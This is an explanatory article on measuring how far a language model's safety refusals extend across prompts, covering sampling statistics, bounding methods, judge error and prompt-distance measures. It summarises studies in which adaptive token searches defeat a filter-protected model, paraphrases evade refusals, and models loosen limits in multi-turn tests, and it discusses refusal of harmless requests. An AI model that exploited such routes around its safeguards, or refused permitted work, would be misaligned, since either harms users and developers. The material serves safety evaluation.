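# Estimating the set of prompts over which a language model's safety behaviour holds

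## What the safe region is and why it can only be estimated

Developers train widely used language models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. But a model may decline a request in one wording and answer it in another, and nobody can list in advance the wordings that will get an answer. Researchers therefore treat safe behaviour as holding over a set of possible inputs, called the safe region, and try to estimate how large that set is and where it ends.

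### Tokens, responses and refusals

A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The prompt is the whole sequence the model receives, and the prompt space is the set of all possible prompts. A trivial edit can change the sequence a good deal. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that one extra space can change how the text splits into tokens.

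The model writes its response one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in the vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. The temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. A token with score s has a probability proportional to e^(s/T). Suppose the first token of a refusal scores two points higher than the first token of a compliant answer. The refusal token is then about 7 times as likely as the other at temperature 1, and about 55 times as likely at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the model always takes the highest-scoring token.

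A model can therefore refuse a prompt on one run and answer the same prompt on the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the label changed between seeds on 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and on 23.6% at temperature 1. Larsen attributes the changes at temperature 0 to rounding in hardware arithmetic and noise in the labelling.

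Refusals come from a further round of training. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a numerical reward, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its responses receive higher rewards. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure in detail. The model learns a tendency to refuse from examples. Nobody writes a rule specifying which prompts it will refuse, so only testing or analysis can show how far the tendency extends.

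Many services add a safety detector, a separate classifier that scores each prompt for harmfulness and labels it harmful if the score exceeds a threshold, τ. The service can then block the prompt or send it elsewhere. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that route queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

### The definition and what it depends on

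Deciding whether a response is harmful takes a judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. Write J(x, y) = 1 when the judge labels the response y to the prompt x harmful, and 0 otherwise. The harm probability of a prompt is

p(x) = Pr[J(x, y) = 1], with y sampled from the model's responses to x.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls the same quantity "query-risk". *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines "elicitation probability" in the same way, but for any behaviour, harmful or not.

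Two choices turn p(x) into a region. One is the scope, meaning the prompts that the safety claim is about, for example all requests that a stated policy says the model should refuse. The other is the harm limit, ε, the largest harm probability at which a prompt still counts as handled safely. The safe region is then

{x in the scope : p(x) ≤ ε}.

Setting ε to zero usually leaves the safe region empty. At any temperature above 0, the model gives every token some chance, so every harmful text has a positive probability after every prompt unless the sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens. Which ε is usable depends on how many queries the model receives. Angell and colleagues calculate that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million probability of harm, produce one harmful output a day on average.

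The region also depends on the configuration of the system. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the response as a function of the prompt and a list of settings that includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's text), the temperature and the maximum length. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much the system prompt can matter. On single harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages, the model's responses were harmless 94.67% of the time without a system prompt and 99.53% with the one used on the company's consumer site. The model version matters too. The preceding version, Fable 5, scored 96.94% without a system prompt, so the update made the measured behaviour slightly worse. These tests left out the detectors that run in production, so a region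 measured for the model alone may not match the region for the complete service.

Conversations need to be treated differently from single requests, because the prompt at each turn includes everything both sides have written so far. Anthropic tests conversations separately, using a second model to play a user who gradually steers towards a harmful goal. Reviewers of those transcripts saw that the tested model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. We can therefore infer little about prompts with a long history from a region estimated on single requests.

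The policy and the judge are harder to define than the settings. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the criterion that an evaluator cares about, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks the policy, from the often inaccurate judge used in its place. A common shortcut is to equate safety with refusal. In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, the model declined to name an injection dose but then gave specific details on how to make an injection safer. The company's deliberately strict grading often marked such responses as harmful, while a rule that looks for refusal phrases could have marked this one as safe.

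Automatic judges disagree with one another and with people. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.23 for a panel of seven, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labellers read 6,642 responses that one automatic judge had marked harmful, and agreed in 1,437 cases. On a subset balanced between harmful and harmless responses, four other automatic judges did on average only slightly better than guessing. The error rate on ordinary output is probably lower, because these responses came largely from attacks and the first judge had marked them all harmful. Rewriting the policy may not help. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found them unlikely to change their verdicts when the evaluator supplied a definition of safety that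 differed from the one they had learned in training. The results of an evaluation may therefore reflect the judge's learned definition instead of the policy the evaluator stated.

### Harmless prompts that the model refuses

A model that refused everything would have a safe region equal to the whole scope, but no one would want to use it. The definition counts only harm, so an evaluation also needs to measure refusals on harmless prompts outside the scope. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes, in terms of sets, how training that raises the refusal probability on harmful prompts can extend the region of refusal to the harmless prompts next to them. This extension is uneven. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) examines clusters of paraphrases that share one harmless intent and finds models that accept one phrasing but refuse a similar one.

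Measures that enlarge the safe region also tend to block more harmless requests. The system prompt that raised Fable 5.1's harmless response rate also raised its refusals of harmless requests, from 0% to 0.34%. For detectors, the threshold τ sets the same trade-off. Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Anthropic set the original Fable 5 safeguards cautiously, knowing that they would catch some harmless requests, and two months later cut its blocks on biology by about 85% to reduce such errors.

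### Share, radius and map

Researchers summarise the safe region because nobody can list every prompt in it. The most common summary is the share of prompts that fall inside it under a prompt distribution, which is a stated rule for drawing prompts at random, such as sampling from user traffic. For a distribution D over the scope, the share is the probability that p(x) ≤ ε when x is drawn from D. Another summary is the radius around one prompt, which is the largest number of changes, under a stated distance, for which the model handles every resulting prompt safely. A map groups prompts by features such as topic, language or length and gives an estimate for each combination, which can show, for example, that failures are concentrated in one language.

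A model's safe share can be nearly 100% even when the radius around most prompts is zero. Suppose a model's scope is every sequence of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, and it fails on one sequence in a million, scattered at random. Its safe share under a uniform draw is 99.9999%, and a test of a thousand random prompts would almost certainly find no failure. But replacing one token of a prompt gives 20 × 50,256 = 1,005,120 other prompts. On average, about one of these is a failure. The chance of at least one failure among them is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,005,120, or about 63%, so the radius is zero around about 63% of prompts.

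Suppose instead that the model fails only when all 20 tokens come from one particular half of the vocabulary. This happens for one sequence in 2²⁰, so the share of sequences that fail is again about one in a million. A typical prompt has ten tokens from the other half, and an attacker must replace all ten to cause a failure, so the typical radius is nine.

Real models show the same split, at least for refusals. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), two GPT-4 series models refused in more than 94% of about 3,200 runs with altered prompts. Yet about a third of the original prompts they refused had at least one variant with the same meaning that they did not refuse. A response that isn't a refusal is not always harmful, so the study gives direct evidence about the radius of refusal but only indirect evidence about the radius of safety.

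### Bounds from above and below

The safe region can be bounded from above or below. The whole scope, minus every prompt where testing has established a failure, is an upper bound. It contains every safe prompt, along with the unsafe ones that no one has found. (One harmful response shows only that p(x) is above zero; showing that it exceeds ε generally takes repeated sampling.) The set of prompts that the model has been proven to handle safely is a lower bound, which leaves out safe prompts for which no proof exists. Huang and colleagues call the search for failures falsification and the construction of proofs verification, and note that verification usually takes more resources.

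A search that finds no failure leaves the upper bound unchanged. It establishes nothing about prompts it did not try, and it may have found no failure because the search itself was weak. For example, Chen and colleagues used 50 harmful requests to attack Llama-3-8B-Instruct, protected by a filter against improbable-looking text. A search that ignored the filter while looking for prompts succeeded on 8.0% of the requests. Against the same protected model and with the same number of steps, a search aimed at the model and filter together succeeded on 88.0%, and with five times the steps on 99.3%. Anyone who had run only the weakest search would have concluded that the protected model resisted 92% of the requests.

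### Counting the prompts

The gap between the bounds would close if someone could test every prompt. Every model has a maximum input length, so the number of prompts is finite, but it is too large to test them all. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are 50,257²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, ways to end a prompt with 20 further tokens. Even a single 20-token prompt has 190 × 50,256² ≈ 4.8 × 10¹¹ variants that differ from it in exactly two tokens, since there are 190 ways to choose the two positions and 50,256 replacements for each. At a billion responses a day, generating one response to each of these variants would take 480 days, and doing the same for the 20-token endings would take 10⁸⁵ days. Jones and colleagues report that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries.

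Most of these sequences are gibberish, but exhaustive testing would be infeasible even without them. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10²⁰ endings would remain. Leaving out the gibberish would also be unsafe, because attackers use optimised strings of tokens that no ordinary user would type.

Text is also discrete. A pixel's brightness can vary by small steps, and mathematicians can sometimes bound how much a program's output changes as it does. This method is not available for text because there is no intermediate value between two tokens. Huang and colleagues note that it is hard even to define an ordering between two texts. A safe response to one prompt therefore does not prove that the response to a prompt one token away will be safe.

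Any conclusion about untested prompts requires an additional assumption. A random sample supports a claim about future prompts if those prompts come from the same distribution. A map of the safe region assumes that the model treats prompts with similar features similarly. An unsuccessful search for failures is evidence of safety only to the extent that the search would have found the failures that exist. Proofs assume the least, but they cover only specified kinds of change to the prompt and often apply to a modified system, such as a detector that averages its output over random alterations of the prompt.

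## Deciding whether a single prompt lies inside the region

A prompt x is inside the safe region if its harm probability, p(x), is at most the harm limit, ε. With a single prompt, the wording and settings stay fixed, and only the model's random choice of tokens varies between runs. Deciding whether the prompt is inside the region is still hard because a widely used model needs a very small ε.

### One response or ten thousand

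A single response is weak evidence about p(x), the probability that the model responds harmfully to prompt x. If p(x) is 1%, the first response has a 99% chance of being harmless. If it is harmless and the evaluator stops there, they will record the prompt as safe, even though it would produce about 10,000 harmful responses in a million queries.

Angell and colleagues measured how much repeated sampling changes the result. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without adding any attack text. Each model answered every request once at temperature 0 and 10,000 times at temperature 1. A small language model trained for the benchmark scored each response from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted responses scoring 0.75 or higher as harmful.

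| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one answer at temperature 0 | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling can also change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with about 1,000 or more it responded harmfully to more.

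A request with p(x) above zero is still inside the safe region if p(x) is below ε, so the right-hand column does not give the share of requests outside the region. To tell which requests are outside, an evaluator needs to know how precisely a count of harmful responses estimates p(x).

### What a count of harmful responses proves

Suppose an evaluator samples n independent responses and the judge marks k of them harmful. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which two statisticians published in 1934, turns n and k into a range for p(x). Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply it to language models. The lower end, p_L, is the harm probability at which a count of k or more would have a chance of only α/2. The upper end, p_U, is the harm probability at which a count of k or fewer would have a chance of only α/2:

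Σ (j = k to n) C(n, j) p_L^j (1 − p_L)^(n−j) = α/2

Σ (j = 0 to k) C(n, j) p_U^j (1 − p_U)^(n−j) = α/2

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j responses out of n. With α = 0.05 the confidence level is 95%, which means that if evaluators repeated the experiment many times, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true p(x). At this confidence level, the prompt is inside the region if p_U is at most ε and outside if p_L is above ε. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

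When no response is harmful, the lower end is zero and the second equation reduces to (1 − p_U)^n = α/2, so

p_U = 1 − (α/2)^(1/n).

If a prompt produces 1,000 harmless responses in a row, the upper limit on its rate of harmful responses is p_U = 1 − 0.025^(1/1000), or about 0.37%. Such a prompt could therefore still produce about 3,700 harmful responses in a million queries. An evaluator who decides in advance to compute only an upper limit can put the whole 5% error probability on that side, which lowers the limit to 0.30%.

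The upper end shrinks roughly as 3.7/n. Showing that p(x) is at most one in a million takes about 3.7 million responses, all of them harmless. Doing this for all 313 StrongREJECT requests would take more than a billion responses per model.

The interval for a prompt's rate of harmful responses is also wide when a few sampled responses are harmful. One harmful response in 10,000 gives an interval from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. Such a prompt is inside the region for ε = 10⁻³ and outside it for ε = 10⁻⁶, but the sample is too small to decide for ε = 10⁻⁴. Ten harmful responses in 10,000 give an interval from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³, so the ends still differ by a factor of almost four.

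The guarantee holds only if the responses are independent draws under the same settings and the evaluator fixes n beforehand. Nazeri and colleagues plotted the interval as samples accumulated for one prompt and found that it jumped whenever a harmful response appeared. An evaluator who watches such a plot and stops when the interval looks favourable no longer has the stated confidence. The stated confidence applies to each prompt separately, so if the evaluator tests 313 prompts, up to about 16 of the 95% intervals can be expected to miss the true value. To have 95% confidence in all of them at once, the evaluator can divide α by 313, which raises the limit after 1,000 harmless responses from 0.37% to 0.94%.

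### Sampling from an altered model

Plain sampling is slow because nearly every response is a refusal. Importance sampling, an old statistical technique for rare events, draws from a different source that produces the rare event often, then corrects for the difference. Angell and colleagues use an altered copy of the tested model as that source, one that gives harmful answers more readily.

Write P(y|x) for the probability that the original model gives response y, and Q(y|x) for the altered copy's probability of the same response. The harm probability is a sum over all responses, and multiplying and dividing each term by Q changes nothing:

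p(x) = Σ P(y|x) J(x, y) = Σ Q(y|x) · [P(y|x)/Q(y|x)] · J(x, y)

The right-hand side is an average over responses from the altered copy, in which each harmful response counts with weight w = P(y|x)/Q(y|x). The evaluator samples n responses from the copy, computes the weight of each harmful one from the two models' token probabilities, adds up the weights and divides by n. This estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is p(x), as long as the copy gives some probability to every harmful response that the original could give. Angell and colleagues ensure this by blending some of the original model's behaviour into the copy.

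If a prompt has p(x) = 10⁻⁴ and the copy answers it harmfully half the time, with harmful answers in the same proportions as in the original, each harmful response has weight 10⁻⁴/0.5 = 0.0002. About 250 of 500 responses from the copy are then harmful, so the estimate of p(x) is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 10⁻⁴, with a typical relative error of 4 or 5%. In 500 responses from the original model, there is a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones, and it would take about five million responses from that model to match the copy's precision.

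Real weights vary, and the variation decides how good the estimate is. Its variance is

(1/n) · [Σ P(y|x)²/Q(y|x) · J(x, y) − p(x)²],

which becomes large when the original gives some harmful response far more probability than the copy does. Small differences also build up, because a weight is a product over all the tokens in the response. If the copy is 10% less likely than the original to choose each of 100 tokens, the response gets a weight of about 38,000. The ideal copy would produce only harmful responses, in the original's own proportions. Every weight would then equal p(x) and the variance would be zero, but sampling from such a copy is generally infeasible. Angell and colleagues instead tried a range of alterations on a tenth of the requests and kept the one that came closest to the ideal. A stronger alteration produces more harm per sample but moves the copy further from the original.

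An unbiased estimate is correct on average over many runs, but any single run can be badly wrong. Suppose half the harm in the example comes from a kind of answer that the copy gives only once in a million responses. A run of 500 samples almost never includes one, so nearly every run gives about half the true value. The rare run that does include one gives a thousand times the true value, because that answer has a weight of 50.

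In tests by Angell and colleagues, estimates from 1,000 responses by an altered model generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 responses by the original model. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate harm probabilities around 10⁻⁴. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, with the largest gains where these were rarest.

Those comparisons cover only probabilities that 10,000 ordinary samples can detect, and they exclude requests for which that sampling found no failures. For one request to Phi-4, the method gave 5 × 10⁻¹². Nobody can check that figure directly, since ordinary sampling would need about 200 billion responses to see one failure. Nazeri and colleagues object that such estimates come without a proven margin of error. The estimate alone therefore cannot guarantee that p(x) is below ε. The method also requires access to the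 model's weights. Its estimate applies only to one exact wording, and a harmless-looking paraphrase can shift p(x) by several orders of magnitude.

A newer method samples from the original model instead of the altered copy. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many responses in parallel and pause at intervals to group the unfinished responses by signals inside the model that help predict whether a response will end in harm. They then copy responses in groups that have few and drop some from groups that have many, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

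For example, suppose 100 unfinished responses start with weight 0.01 each, and two of them look likely to turn harmful. The method can continue 50 copies drawn from those two, each with weight 0.0004, and 50 drawn from the other 98, each with weight 0.0196. The sum of the weights of the finished harmful responses is an unbiased estimate of p(x), and a poor grouping only makes it noisier. Because every token comes from the original model, evaluators who change their definition of harm can rescore the same responses.

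### Bounds from the tree of possible responses

Sampling leaves some chance that the interval is wrong. Another approach uses the model's token probabilities, which are available as exact numbers. The possible responses to a prompt form a tree. The root is the prompt, each branch adds one token, and the probability of a partial response is the product of the token probabilities along its path. Adding up the probabilities of all the harmful responses would give p(x) exactly. However, there are as many possible responses as possible prompts of the same length, so any program can explore only a small part of the tree.

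Nazeri and colleagues add up the probabilities of the harmful branches that a search has found so far. Probabilities cannot be negative, so this partial sum is a lower bound on p(x). They also assume that text which has become harmful stays harmful whatever follows, so the program can count a branch's full probability as soon as the judge marks its beginning as harmful. The search uses a score based on the model's internal activations and each branch's probability to choose where to look next. A bad score makes the search less efficient, but the lower bound still holds.

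Tests of the method used a few prompts and a budget of about 1,000 generated tokens. For one dangerous request to Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1, the search gave a proven lower bound of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ on the probability of a harmful response. Plain sampling with the same budget found no harmful response, and its Clopper–Pearson interval ran from 0 to 5.2%. For a question about robbing a bank, put to the same model at temperature 0.4, the proven bound was 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, so that prompt lies outside the region if ε is one in a million. Other bounds were far smaller, down to 10⁻¹⁴ and below for a prompt to Phi-4, and such bounds can't show that a prompt lies outside the region for almost any usable ε.

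This method can show that a prompt is outside the region but never that it is inside, because the partial sum gives no information about the unexplored branches, which might all be harmless or all harmful.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, also obtain an upper bound, by tracking the harmless and unexplored branches. Their program, also called BEAVER, starts with the prompt alone and repeatedly takes the most probable unresolved branch. If the branch is a complete response, the judge labels it. If it is incomplete, the program runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and each token creates a new unresolved branch. The harm probability is then at least the total probability of the responses labelled harmful, and at most that total plus the probability of all unresolved branches. Both bounds hold after every step, and further steps never widen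 the gap between them. The program stops when no unresolved branch has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when it runs out of budget.

Suppose, for example, that a model's responses are always two words long. The first word is "Sorry" with probability 0.90, "Sure" with 0.07 or "Well" with 0.03. After "Sorry", the second word is "no" (0.95) or "but" (0.05). After "Sure", it is "steps" (0.80) or "no" (0.20). Of these four responses, the judge counts only "Sure, steps" as harmful. The tolerance is 0.03.

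| Step | What the program does | Lower bound on p(x) | Upper bound on p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the model on the prompt: "Sorry" 0.90, "Sure" 0.07, "Well" 0.03 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Extends "Sorry": "Sorry, no" 0.855, "Sorry, but" 0.045 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Labels "Sorry, no" harmless | 0 | 0.145 |
| 4 | Extends "Sure": "Sure, steps" 0.056, "Sure, no" 0.014 | 0 | 0.145 |
| 5 | Labels "Sure, steps" harmful | 0.056 | 0.145 |
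| 6 | Labels "Sorry, but" harmless | 0.056 | 0.100 |

The program stops here, after running the model three times. "Well" (0.03) and "Sure, no" (0.014) remain unresolved, and their total of 0.044 is the gap between the bounds. The prompt is outside the region for ε = 0.05 and inside it for ε = 0.15. For ε = 0.08 the program would have to continue with a smaller tolerance. The harmful branches alone would have given the lower bound of 0.056 but no upper bound.

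Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that extends one branch per run of the model can reach a given tolerance in fewer runs than taking the most probable branch first. The judge can be any procedure that reads only the response and always gives the same response the same label, such as a word search, a code analyser, a trained classifier or a language model without randomness. The program needs the model's next-token probabilities, so outsiders generally cannot use it on a model they reach only through a company's interface.

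The researchers tested five open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts, all with system prompts written to provoke failures. They set the equivalent of ε at 10%, a very lenient limit, and cut responses off at 16 tokens for the email task and 32 for the other two. The table shows how many prompts BEAVER placed outside the region, placed inside it or left undecided.

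| Model | Insecure code: outside / inside / undecided | Toxic text: outside / inside / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The researchers compared BEAVER with a program that samples complete responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxic text, BEAVER placed 7.6 times as many prompts outside the region as this program did, with less than a quarter of the model runs. On code, it placed 1.2 times as many. A prompt took about two minutes on these two tasks, and by checking 32 prompts at once the researchers finished 300 in under 25 minutes. All but the largest model ran on one graphics processor.

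With these settings, the program can rarely prove bounds for much smaller values of ε, because it discards the least likely tokens to save memory and counts their probability as unresolved. On code and toxic text, the discarded probability alone averaged about 2%, so the program could rarely prove a harm probability below 2%. Reducing the tolerance also takes much more computation. For Qwen3-4B on code, each tenfold reduction took five to seven times as many model runs, and at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ the bounds were still 0.15 apart on average.

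Even refusals can be hard to verify. In a further test, two models reasoned in writing before they answered a toxic prompt. When the reasoning of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking ended in a decision to refuse, BEAVER could prove the answer safe in only 1 of 301 cases, because the probability was spread over many differently worded refusals, each with a probability below the tolerance.

Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with their own implementation of Nazeri and colleagues' method, and BEAVER placed more prompts outside the region on both tasks. For toxic text from Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER placed 47 of 50 prompts outside the region and the other method placed 20. That test used the 10% limit, which suits a program that starts with the most likely responses. A search directed at harm may find a harmful branch with a probability of 10⁻⁷, which is far below BEAVER's tolerance.

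Bounded model checking, an established technique from software verification, takes a similar approach by examining every state that a system can reach within a fixed number of steps. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) treat each partial text as a state. From each state, they follow the most probable next tokens until the tokens' combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 80%, or their number reaches a limit, such as 15. They assign the remaining probability to a single end state. A standard model checker then computes the probability that a property eventually holds or always holds, for example the probability that the text's wording ever becomes more male than female.

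The answer is exact for the reduced tree, which may leave out most of the original. If 20% of the probability goes to the end state at each of five steps, only 0.8⁵, or 33%, remains. A result of zero therefore does not show that the full model never produces the text. The number of states also grows quickly. A five-token continuation by Mistral-7B needed about 255,000 states and more than 13 hours of computing, and the longest texts in the study were ten tokens long.

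### When the judge is wrong

All of these methods estimate how often the judge says "harmful", which is not quite p(x) as the policy intends it. Let r be the share of truly harmful responses that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. If p is the true harm probability, the judge flags responses at the rate

m = r·p + f·(1 − p).

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use this formula for content moderation at Pinterest and note that most flags are false when violations are rare. Suppose p is 0.01% and the judge catches every harmful response but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The measured rate is then 0.11%, eleven times the true rate, and ten out of eleven flags are false. Taking more samples makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct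 this error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the same pattern for accuracy scores, where an imperfect judge inflates low rates and deflates high ones.

If the evaluator knows r and f, solving the formula for p removes the bias:

p = (m − f)/(r − f).

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the limit instead, comparing the measured rate with f + (r − f)·ε. Both corrections need a very accurate f when p is small. In the example, where f is 0.10%, an estimate of 0.09% gives a corrected rate of 0.02%, twice the true rate, and an estimate of 0.11% gives about zero. Measuring f accurately enough to find p to within about 10% would take roughly ten million reliably labelled harmless responses. Dobi and colleagues warn that error rates may differ between easy and hard material, so the labelled responses should come from the same source as the ones under test.

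Having people check the flagged responses usually takes less work. In the example, the judge would flag about 1,100 of a million responses, and a small team could read those to find the 100 that are harmful. This removes the false flags but doesn't catch the harmful responses that the judge missed.

A zero-failure result is weaker evidence when the judge misses some harm. If the judge flags none of 1,000 responses, the 0.37% limit applies to r·p, where r is the share of harmful responses the judge catches and p is the true rate of harm. If the judge catches one harmful response in five, p could be as high as about 1.8%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge with a similar detection rate, used on automated agents that handle transactions. When r is unknown, according to the study, finding no failures puts no limit on p, and only independent human labels can provide one.

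Importance sampling can magnify a single false flag. In the earlier example, a harmful response had a weight of 0.0002, but a harmless one has a weight of about 2, because the original model gives such responses twice as often as the altered copy does. One false flag among 500 responses therefore adds 2/500, or 0.4%, to the estimate, when the true value is 0.01%. With f at 0.1%, more than a fifth of runs would contain at least one false flag.

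The repeated-sampling results are open to the same doubt. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response to 63% of requests, even if the model never produced a harmful one. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the StrongREJECT judge wrongly flags responses less often than this. If false flags were equally likely on every model and request, they could account for at most 17.9% of requests, far fewer than the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. But models word their refusals differently, and a judge may wrongly flag some wordings more often than others.

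The bounds from output trees are exact only with respect to the judge's labels, which can be wrong. In several tests, Nazeri and colleagues used lists of words as the judge, and a response can contain a listed word without giving any help. A lower bound on harm is easy to check because the search returns the responses it counted, and a person can read them. An upper bound depends on every "harmless" label being right, including those on responses nobody has read.

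## Measuring distance between prompts and how refusals change under rewording

Testing one prompt shows only how a model responds to that wording. To say how far safe behaviour extends beyond it, an evaluator has to decide which other prompts count as close. Researchers measure closeness in several ways, and two prompts that are close by one measure can be far apart by another.

### Counting edits and comparing meanings

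The simplest measure is ℓ0 distance, the number of positions at which two prompts with the same number of tokens differ. Edit distance also works for prompts of different lengths. It is the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one prompt into the other. For attacks that keep the request and add text to the end, researchers often count only the added tokens.

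A paraphrase keeps the meaning of a request, however many words it changes, so a person or a model has to judge whether two prompts are paraphrases. To get a number instead, researchers use a sentence encoder, a model that converts a text x into a list of numbers, E(x), called an embedding. Its developers train it to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

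sim(x, y) = E(x) · E(y) / (|E(x)| |E(y)|),

which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The table compares four changes to the request "How do I start a fire in a warehouse?" For simplicity, it treats each word as one token and ignores punctuation.

| Changed prompt | ℓ0 distance | Edit distance | Effect on the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I prevent a fire in a warehouse? | 1 | 1 | Reverses it |
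| Please, how do I start a fire in a warehouse? | None (lengths differ) | 1 | Keeps it |
| What is the quickest way to torch a warehouse? | 7 | 7 | Keeps it |
| The original, followed by "Refuse to answer and explain the danger." | None (lengths differ) | 7 | Makes it harmless |

Replacing one word reverses the request, while replacing seven of the nine words leaves it intact. Adding "please" inserts only one word but shifts every later word by one position. If an evaluator padded the original with a blank to make the lengths equal, all ten positions would differ. An added ending can also change what the user wants. Chen and colleagues give a similar example, in which the ending asks the model to refuse and explain the danger.

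Embeddings handle paraphrases better, but they can miss reversals of meaning. The first changed prompt shares its topic and eight of its nine words with the original, so many encoders would place the two close together. The distance also depends on the encoder. Embedding space is continuous, but most points between two embeddings correspond to no prompt. No practical procedure lists every prompt within a given distance of an embedding, so an evaluator can only sample them.

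### How a typo changes several tokens

Like an extra space, a typo can change how text splits into tokens. *TokSuite* (2025) gives the example of "doctor", which is one token for the multilingual model mBERT, while the misspelling "doctro" is two, "doc" and "tro". Swapping two letters therefore replaces one token and inserts another, which is a token edit distance of two. Because the number of tokens changes, no ℓ0 radius covers this typo, and neither would a proof that allows only substitutions.

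Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, corrupted text either by replacing random characters or by dropping random words. At the same rate of corruption, replacing characters produced 4 to 10 times as much token edit distance as dropping words. Dropping a word removes only that word's tokens, whereas changing a character makes the tokenizer split the surrounding word again. The size of the effect depends on the tokenizer, so the same typo can be a much larger change for one model than for another.

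More token edits don't always mean a larger change in behaviour. Tao and colleagues found that, at equal token distance, removing a meaningful word changed a model's representation of the text more than respelling one did. They measured embeddings and next-token predictions, so the result bears only indirectly on refusals. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which the text stays the same but the model receives it one character per token, so nearly every token changes. Models further trained on instructions could still produce sensible text, but models trained only to predict text could not.

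Tokenization can also make a known failure disappear. Chen and colleagues' search against the model and filter together succeeded on 88.0% of requests when it checked that each ending kept the same tokens after conversion to text and back, but on only 9.3% without that check. An evaluator who reports a radius therefore needs to say whether it counts characters or tokens and, if tokens, which tokenizer produced them.

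### How far a harmful meaning extends

Enough edits will turn any harmful request into a harmless one. Chen and colleagues use this to limit the radius over which a prompt can keep its harmful meaning. Let K(x) be the smallest number of token positions whose information someone would have to remove to make the request x harmless. Replacing a word with a synonym does not count, because the information remains. By definition, some prompt K(x) substitutions away is harmless. If R(x) is the largest radius within which every prompt is still harmful, then

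R(x) ≤ K(x) − 1.

If a request is harmful only as long as it contains either a dangerous action or its target, an editor has to remove both to make it harmless, so K is 2 and the radius is at most 1. In the warehouse example, replacing "start" with "prevent" is enough, so K is 1 and the radius is 0.

Chen and colleagues estimated K for 50 requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. The limit, K − 1, averaged 2.12 tokens, so the average K was 3.12. Repeating each request five times within one prompt raised the average limit to 14.60 (5 × 3.12 − 1), because an editor then has to remove the information from every copy. These figures depend on the annotators' judgement of when a request stops being harmful. Someone who looked for one-word reversals might find a lower K for many of these requests.

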